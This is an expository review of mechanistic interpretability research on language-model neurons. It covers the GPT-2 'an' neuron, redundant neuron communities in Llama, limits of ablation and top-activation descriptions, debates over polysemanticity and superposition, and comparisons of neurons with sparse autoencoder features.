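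They then used activation patching, copying one neuron's activation at a time from the apple text to the lemon text. Let D be the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a". The share of the difference that a patch restores is

recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon).

Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50%, while restoring the entire MLP layer recovered 49%, so the rest of the layer did nothing useful here. The neuron has this effect because the dot product of its output weights with the vector for "an" is far higher than that of any other neuron, so it more or less adds "an" to the residual stream. On the larger sample of text, "an" was almost always the top prediction when the neuron's activation was above 10.

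When Miller and Neo submitted the project, Neel Nanda commented that the phrase "encoding for an" sounded as if the neuron activates on "an", when it actually predicts "an". The difference matters because a neuron that promotes "an" could detect that "apple" is coming up, or it could amplify a prediction that earlier layers have already computed.

Neuron 892 seems closer to an amplifier. In the comments on their post, Miller and Neo reported that its input weights also line up with "an" and that no single earlier layer stands out as the source of its activation. They called it at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron.

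A neuron that promotes one token can respond to several contexts. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, selected neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia by their output weights alone, then looked for the attention heads that activate them. One neuron that promotes "number" gets input from one head in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and from another in phrases such as "passport number", much like an "either" gate. Setting these heads to zero lowered the probability of the promoted token only slightly. Neo and colleagues suggested that other heads may have the same effect.

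### How the model knows which article to use

Miller and Neo left open how the model predicts what the next word will be. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) partly answers this question for three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Kim and Lee trained a classifier to tell from a word's embedding whether the word starts with a vowel or consonant sound, using only words whose spelling matches their initial sound. It then correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". When they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the models seem to store this property along a single direction.

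Kim and Lee also found that, just before the article, the models' late layers contain a forecast of the word after it. Changing this forecast along the vowel direction switched the article in 84–90% of cases at the most effective layers. This is good evidence that the forecast affects the choice of article, but the experiment doesn't identify which neurons or heads produce the forecast.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoder features to trace more of the path in Qwen-3 14B. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model activates features for "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". The "accountant" features had much less effect when the features that promote "an" were frozen, so they work partly through those features. If GPT-2 Large works in a similar way, neuron 892 probably comes near the end of the chain, after earlier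 layers have predicted the noun.

### Finding groups without choosing a task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire looked for neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what those neurons should do. Earlier studies started from tasks that people chose, such as subject–verb agreement or the addition problems that were used to find the 28 addition neurons.

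They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the model's top prediction ŷ:

score = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|.

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how quickly the log-probability of ŷ changes with h. Their product estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. With h = 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the log-probability would fall by about 0.6, which is a 45% drop in probability. The estimate assumes a linear effect, but it takes little compute because one forward and one backward pass cover all the neurons. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

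Next, they linked neurons that made the top five on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. If two unrelated neurons each made the top five on 1% of the ten million prompts, both would make it on the same prompt about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 31. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above that, so two neurons this active would need to share about 1,250 prompts to be linked.

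Shilov and colleagues then used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into densely linked groups, which they call communities. They pooled the results from six resolution settings, which control how finely the algorithm divides the graph. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Neurons can matter on the same prompts without doing the same job, so the researchers tested each community by ablation on new prompts. Each test sets neurons to zero in some or all of the community's layers and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction. A community has to pass all three tests in the same layers:

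| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model had been certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean the token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean it had fallen to about 82%. Layer necessity is tested because some layers barely matter for a given prompt, and any group of neurons would seem sufficient in those layers.

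"Sufficient" here means that a community can replace the other MLP neurons in its own layers. It can't produce the prediction by itself, and the test leaves all attention layers, the MLP neurons in other layers, and everything at earlier tokens working.

### Removing and keeping the six neurons

One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an". This shows that the community matters mostly after "an". To find out how often it matters there, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, and tested its six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

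| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's original probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is most of it. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

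Removing six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016 neurons in these layers, which is a little odd. Perhaps many of the others promote words that suit the topic regardless of their first letter, and the six normally outweigh them. The "crucial" example fits this explanation, but the ablations don't test it.

Removing the six neurons barely changed the model's output on some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where "example" is the obvious next word and the rest of the model can predict it.

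### Why no single neuron is necessary

To see how the six neurons share the work, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed. They removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers except the four always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of the six. Some of the results are:

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
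| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest, since it recovers most of the effect alone, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

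Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose that without the six neurons, the model scores words starting with a consonant 3 points higher than words starting with a vowel. Suppose also that the neurons add 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 points to the words starting with a vowel, and that the model converts their final lead into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−lead).

| Neurons left | Points added | Lead of vowel-initial words | Their probability |
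|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 15 | 12 | 1.00 |
| All except the strongest | 10 | 7 | 1.00 |
| All except the two strongest | 6 | 3 | 0.95 |
| The three weakest | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The strongest alone | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| None | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

In this example every neuron always adds its full number of points, but the probability is so close to 1 that losing 5 of the 15 points barely changes it. The real neurons may also compensate for one another. They are in different layers, so a later neuron could respond more strongly when an earlier one is missing. Comparing the later neurons' activations before and after an ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

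### What this does to single-neuron ablation

Removing these six neurons one at a time would have no effect worth reporting, but that would not show that none of them helps choose a word after "an". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why using the counterfactual theory of causation. On the simplest version of that theory, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test misses them all. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about interventions on language models, that an ablation with no effect does not show that a component played no causal role.

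This weakens some negative results. For example, Gurnee and colleagues saw small effects when they ablated gender and occupation neurons one at a time, but other neurons may carry the same information.

One solution is to remove the shared feature direction instead of the neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) did this in a language model with logic units in its MLP layers. Ablating a unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed the predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance". The ratio shows that the model uses the direction, although the increase in loss may have been small in absolute terms.

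Another solution is to remove neurons in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. The community method helps mainly by suggesting which groups to test.

In another community, by contrast, one neuron is critical. This community has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model copy names from earlier in a text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the community changed the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing the critical neuron, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so single-neuron ablation would have found it.

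In both cases, the researchers had already removed the other MLP neurons in the community's layers. This strengthens the evidence that the "an" neurons are redundant, because the six could replace one another without help from the removed neurons. But it makes the result for the copying neuron less certain, because some of the removed neurons might have partly compensated for its loss in the intact model.

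### Group ablations can mislead too

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on their usual output, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

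Shilov and colleagues also set neurons to zero, so the same doubt applies to their communities. The "an" neurons are probably not constant, because a constant push towards vowel-initial words would interfere with predictions after "a" and "the". Replacing their activations with the values they take on other words would test more directly whether they respond to "an".

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step made the model favour "France" over "Paris". This switch worked in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer.

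Such alternatives were more common when the model's answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. This would be explained if the neurons' effects on the scores add up. If 12 neurons can shift the scores by 8 points in total, two separate halves can shift them by 4 points each, which is enough to overcome a lead of 3 but not a lead of 5. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory, partly because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

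### How much of the model the communities cover

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities that passed their tests. The examples they present include:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | Top prediction before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "are" (100%) | "is" (65%) |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5 | "each" (81%) | "their" (67%) |
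| Choose the ending after "22" | 21 | 9 | "nd" (100%) | "th" (99%) |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "fractions" (21%) | "fractions" (74%) |

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. Requiring a community to pass in at least four layers together lowered the share to 8.7%, and requiring at least twelve lowered it to 3.3%. Limiting communities to 16 neurons reduced the original 10.3% to 6.7%.

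As a random baseline, the researchers swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which kept the communities' sizes and layers the same. This comparison came from a separate run that used one million prompts to find communities. The real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. The baseline may be this high because a prompt counts as covered if the community passes in just one layer. If one strong neuron accounts for most of the effect in that layer, the community can pass regardless of its other members.

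The 10.3% is the share of prompts covered, and a prompt counts as covered even if a community accounts for only one of the model's 32 layers. The other 31 layers may do most of the computation. The covered prompts also tend to involve simple behaviour. When a language model sorted the communities by function, it labelled 42% as completing common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular tokens, and fewer than 4% as involving retrieval or computation. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

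The method could also miss many groups. It covers only the last token of a prompt, leaves out the last two layers, and assigns each neuron to a single community at each resolution, even if the neuron has several functions. The results depend on which texts the researchers used, and common behaviours are easier to find than rare ones. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on what small groups of neurons could explain.

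## Descriptions drawn from a neuron's strongest activations

To name a neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the few passages that activate the neuron most. For neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model, those passages were mostly parts of German words, although the neuron also responded to "prime factors". The ten sentences that activated the neuron most make up 0.006% of the 164,246 in the collection, so a name based on them uses a very small and unusual sample.

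### A neuron with three clear meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how such a sample can mislead. They studied BERT, an older Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once, and collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in different datasets. The questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. The sentences from novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list alone looked like good evidence that the neuron detected something different.

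The "neurons" in this study are entries in BERT's final vector at a special token added to the start of each input, not MLP neurons. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole sentence. Neuron 221 is one of its 768 entries. It has no ReLU of its own, so concepts are less likely to line up with it, and the problem may be less severe for MLP neurons than the study suggests.

To find out how common the effect is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Each set held the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

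| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's ten strongest activations is no evidence that the neuron is a better unit than any other direction. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

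### Why the lists look so convincing

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset fills its own region of the space, so a simple linear classifier can tell the datasets apart. A made-up example in two dimensions shows what follows. The neuron reads only the first coordinate:

| Group of sentences | Dataset | Position | Activation |
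|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | Quora | (5, 4) | 5 |
| Questions about jobs | Quora | (2, 6) | 2 |
| Events with a date | Wikipedia | (5, −4) | 5 |
| Census figures | Wikipedia | (1, −6) | 1 |

The first coordinate doesn't represent songs or dates, although the sentences that activate it most strongly are all about songs on Quora and all contain dates on Wikipedia. Some group of sentences has to lie farthest out in any direction, and its members share a topic because they are neighbours.

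The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's strongest sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a visible pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than for those without one (0.010). This supports the explanation but doesn't show how many of the patterns it accounts for. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

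A few unusual sentences added to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest activations for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%.

They also found directions with a more stable meaning by looking at the whole range of activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, though this is still far above the one in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent. So some directions in BERT keep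 their meaning across datasets, but most of those that seem meaningful in one dataset do not.

### GPT-4 as annotator

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
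2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. Score: the program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the simulation captures, so a score of 0.7 means it captures about half. Only 5,203 descriptions, or 1.7%, scored that high.

A low score may occur because the neuron has no simple meaning, because it has one but GPT-4 missed it, or because the description is right but the simulation is poor. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that nobody knows how reliably one language model can predict another's activations.

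A description can also score highly while missing something the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0, 5 and 0, and the description covers only the third token. A simulation of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 misses the activation on the fifth token, yet its correlation with the real activations is 0.88.

Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit it and on no others, and looked for exceptions of both kinds. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model then behaved as if the described concept had changed. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. The error rates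 are stronger evidence against the descriptions, because redundancy can't explain a description's failure to predict when its own neuron fires. It could explain the weak causal effects, since changing one neuron may do nothing if others carry the same information, as the six "an" neurons showed.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

One possible remedy is to give each neuron several descriptions instead of one. PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, a much broader sample than the ten strongest. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups, and a language model describes each group from its 20 strongest passages.

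To score a description, they have a language model write ten texts that fit it and compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's single description | 0.64 | not available |
| Single description from a competing method | not available | 0.55 |
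| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The average PRISM description is about as good as OpenAI's single one, so the gain comes entirely from picking the best of five. Some of that gain is luck, because if all five descriptions were useless and the ten texts for each behaved like random ones, the best of the five would still have an average AUC of about 0.61. The actual score is well above that for GPT-2 XL (0.85) and somewhat above it for Llama (0.71). Kopf and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, and there even the best of five was no better than the competing method's single description (0.57 for both in GPT-2 Small, and 0.54 against 0.58 in a Gemma model).

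Neither the best nor the average score shows how much of a neuron's activity the five descriptions explain together. PRISM measures how similar the descriptions are and treats a neuron as polysemantic if they differ widely. The number of groups can't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the algorithm always makes five.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of groups vary and adds feedback. The program writes one broad description, splits it into single conditions, and groups similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description for about five rounds, using the correlation between predicted and real activations as a guide. In selected layers of three current models, the rewriting raised this correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 in layer 5 of Qwen3-4B. The comparison is with the same program before rewriting, so it measures the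 benefit of feedback but not of allowing several meanings.

The highest layer average, 0.66, still corresponds to less than half of the variation. The program found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. This could be a real difference between the models, or the grouping may be finer for one of them.

Counting a neuron's meanings also requires deciding when two meanings are different. The triggers that PRISM found for one GPT-2 XL neuron include quantities and indefinite articles. PRISM treats this neuron as polysemantic, whereas other researchers had called it possibly monosemantic. But "a" often begins a quantity, as in "a dozen" or "a week", so the two triggers may be less separate than their descriptions suggest.

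### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one explanation for it. People often use the two words interchangeably, which makes every polysemantic neuron look like evidence for superposition.

A simple alternative is that feature directions don't line up with the neurons, as in the slanted example at the start. Another is that the network uses a combination of features. To multiply x and y, for example, a ReLU network can approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² from straight pieces and subtract one from the other. Some of its neurons then fire when x + y is large, because the sum is more useful here than x or y alone. A researcher who varies x and y separately would find that such a neuron responds to both and might call it polysemantic, although the network has just two features in two dimensions.

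In cases like these, some rotation of the layer's activations would give every feature its own axis, which is impossible under superposition because there are more features than axes.

The observer may also lack the right concept. Someone who had never heard of mammals might call a neuron polysemantic because it responds to whales, bats and dogs. According to two arguments from 2026, much apparent polysemanticity arises this way, because researchers overlooked a property that the inputs share.

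### Same word, different meaning

The first argument concerns spelling. A neuron that fires for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river seems to mix two concepts, but it may just be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 English words that each have two clearly different meanings, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pairs. If c is the similarity of two unrelated words, W the increase from sharing a word and M the increase from sharing a meaning, and if the two effects simply add up, the similarities are:

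| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | c + W + M | c + W |
| Different word | c + M | c |

In every model, pairs with the same word and different meanings were more similar than pairs of synonyms, so W is larger than M. Ait Hou and Hwa report the difference between these two cells as a share of the full range:

R = (W − M) / (W + M).

R is easy to misread because it is zero when the two effects are equal. The word's share of the increase is W / (W + M) = (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, R averages 0.45, so the word's share is about 73%.

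We should expect the same token to activate many of the same neurons, since the model starts from the same embedding each time. Ait Hou and Hwa respond that R is higher in the first MLP layer than in the embeddings. But in GPT-2 the difference is only 0.735 against 0.713, and by the second layer R is well below its value in the embeddings. In the two bidirectional models, it is lower from the first layer. These figures fit a simpler account, in which models represent the word first and its meaning gradually over later layers.

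Shared word forms may account for some of the polysemanticity cited as evidence for superposition. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron, about 57% shared a word form, though this figure covers only words with several meanings and counts pairs of inputs rather than neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms in GPT-2, on average only 10.4% of the neurons previously classed as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

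The category of "sense-blind" units, which respond equally to both meanings of a word, includes more than word detectors. One sparse autoencoder feature in it responds to 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it doesn't represent the form of one word. Spelling also can't explain the Pythia neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common.

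### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata makes a second, far more ambitious argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published at Goodfire in October 2026. Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and OpenAI's 2023 descriptions, now thinks that he and others misread the main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have one central meaning.

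Cammarata's leading example is the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts. In 2020, the images generated for it seemed to rule out a common property. Cammarata looked again and concluded that it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

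Almost any two things have some property in common, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence. The flames and the dobermann are better evidence for "V shape", which explains them while "cats and cars" does not. Cat legs, which also activated the neuron in 2020, are a less obvious fit.

For neurons whose triggers don't share a single property, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related triggers as it learns. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which is related to "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr".

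His figures come from preliminary audits, and a technical companion paper is still to come:

| Model | What he counted | Share with one main meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons, by simulation score | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In Qwen, about 7% of poles had two related meanings, and Cammarata did not yet understand another 2–4%.

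Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7% to 90% on one scale. The standard for the first figure was a description that predicts about half of a neuron's variation, while the standard for the others was one main meaning, with room for offshoots. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the share. A neuron that responds to one concept with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations has two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

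The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more informative because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the gap must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both. Scoring the new descriptions by simulation, as OpenAI did in 2023, would separate the two effects.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda and that he sees no significant change to the big picture. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete account. That worry would apply even if Cammarata is right about how neurons acquire their meanings. A later layer that reads only the "iy" neuron can't distinguish "diy" from "do it yourself",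 whether the two share the neuron through a chain of similarities or by chance.

### Predictions that could settle it

The explanations differ in what they predict about a neuron's triggers:

| Explanation | Relation between triggers | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | None, but they rarely occur together | Known triggers don't help predict new ones |
| Directions at an angle to the neurons | None needed | A rotation of the layer separates all the features |
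| Shared word form | Same spelling | Other meanings of the word activate the neuron, synonyms do not |
| Recursive generalization | A chain of similarities | New triggers resemble old ones and appear after them in training |

Checking a neuron at several stages of training would test the last row directly, since "iy" should come before "diy". Predicting new triggers from a proposed meaning and then running them, including near misses, would be more convincing. For example, Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata describing a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. Such a neuron should not activate when the bargain breaks, or when the expensive product turns out to be worth its price.

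Some observations don't help to decide. Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons, but superposition predicts this too, because a larger model has more neurons to divide its features among. (Strong activations are also often cleaner than weak ones, so an audit that looks mostly at strong ones will find more neurons with a single meaning.)

Toy networks show that unrelated features can share a neuron. Adler and colleagues chose the pairs in their networks themselves, so one neuron's four target pairs had no hidden meaning in common. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, all 100 inputs played the same role, and each neuron still belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 of them. Cammarata's argument therefore depends on language models differing from these toy networks, perhaps because so many of the things they learn about resemble one another. The Pythia phrase neurons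 would be a good place to test this, since they have the most miscellaneous triggers of any neurons described so far.

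## Neurons compared with learned features

Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main meaning goes against several years of practice, in which many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study and used the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead. Studies comparing the two disagree partly because they measure different things. Some measure how clearly a person or a language model can describe each unit, some measure how few units can account for a behaviour, and others check how closely the units match the original computation, since an autoencoder or transcoder is a second network that only approximates the first. How easy a unit is to describe doesn't show whether it corresponds to a real part of the original model's computation.

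### Why features replaced neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's activations and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features, each a weighted combination of the neurons.

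One of these features detects Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature has a coefficient with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activation follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one example in Arabic script. Studying the neurons one by one would therefore have missed the feature.

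To compare typical units, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from across each unit's activation range, divided into 11 equal intervals, because polysemantic neurons often look clear at their strongest activations. He rated 412 intervals from 162 units. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

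The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude judge, from a description of each unit, which tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that features can be much clearer than neurons, although it relies partly on one rater who was also an author. It is weaker evidence about current models. Llama-3.1-8B has almost 900 times as many MLP neurons as the model studied, and they are gated, so they may be less likely to combine unrelated features.

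Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, found a similar gap in two larger models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They looked at the units that respond when a model recalls a fact and scored them by simulation, much as OpenAI had done in 2023, with GPT-4o-mini predicting the activations. Features scored about 0.6 on average, roughly four times as high as neurons.

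The fourfold gap is partly due to averaging. A single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, and the many weak ones lower their average. When Chen and colleagues scored units one at a time, the most active features reached about 0.7 and the most active neurons stayed below 0.4. The features' location doesn't explain the difference. The best ones came from the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer, but features trained on the MLP activations still scored about 0.6.

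Features also seemed to matter more for the answer. Removing one residual-stream feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, around three times the effect of removing one neuron. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Chen and colleagues removed a feature by replacing the whole activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, minus that feature, and errors in the reconstruction can themselves lower that probability. Other neurons may also compensate for the loss of one, as they did after "an".

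Their test of selectivity doesn't have this problem. They picked out the features and neurons linked to five kinds of fact, then varied the share of 2,591 test facts that were of those kinds. The features' average activation rose steadily with that share. The neurons were already active when none of the facts were relevant, and their average activation barely changed as the share rose from 60% to 100%.

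### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

If neurons are hard to describe, a circuit made of them might need far more units than one made of features. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", the next word should be "like", and after "The athlete that the manager", it should be "likes".

They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they fixed all units outside it at their average activations and calculated

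faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0).

Here m_M is the value for the intact model and m_0 is the value with every unit fixed. Suppose the intact model has a lead of 5 points, the model with all units fixed has a lead of 1, and the circuit alone has a lead of 4.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and leaves the other units working. If the lead is then 1.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

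Earlier comparisons on this benchmark favoured autoencoder features, but Arora and colleagues found that two changes closed the gap. The first was to measure neurons' activations before the output weights are applied. A layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, whose output vectors add up to 4,096 numbers, and previous studies treated these numbers as the neurons. One neuron can contribute to nearly all of them, so a circuit might need thousands of outputs to preserve what a single neuron does. Measuring the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this works because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons, whereas nothing comparable acts on the individual outputs.

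The second change was to the method for ranking neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the contrasting sentence to its value on the original one. It averages the gradient of m over the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. This takes ten backward passes in this set-up, and the estimates tend to be noisy in deep models.

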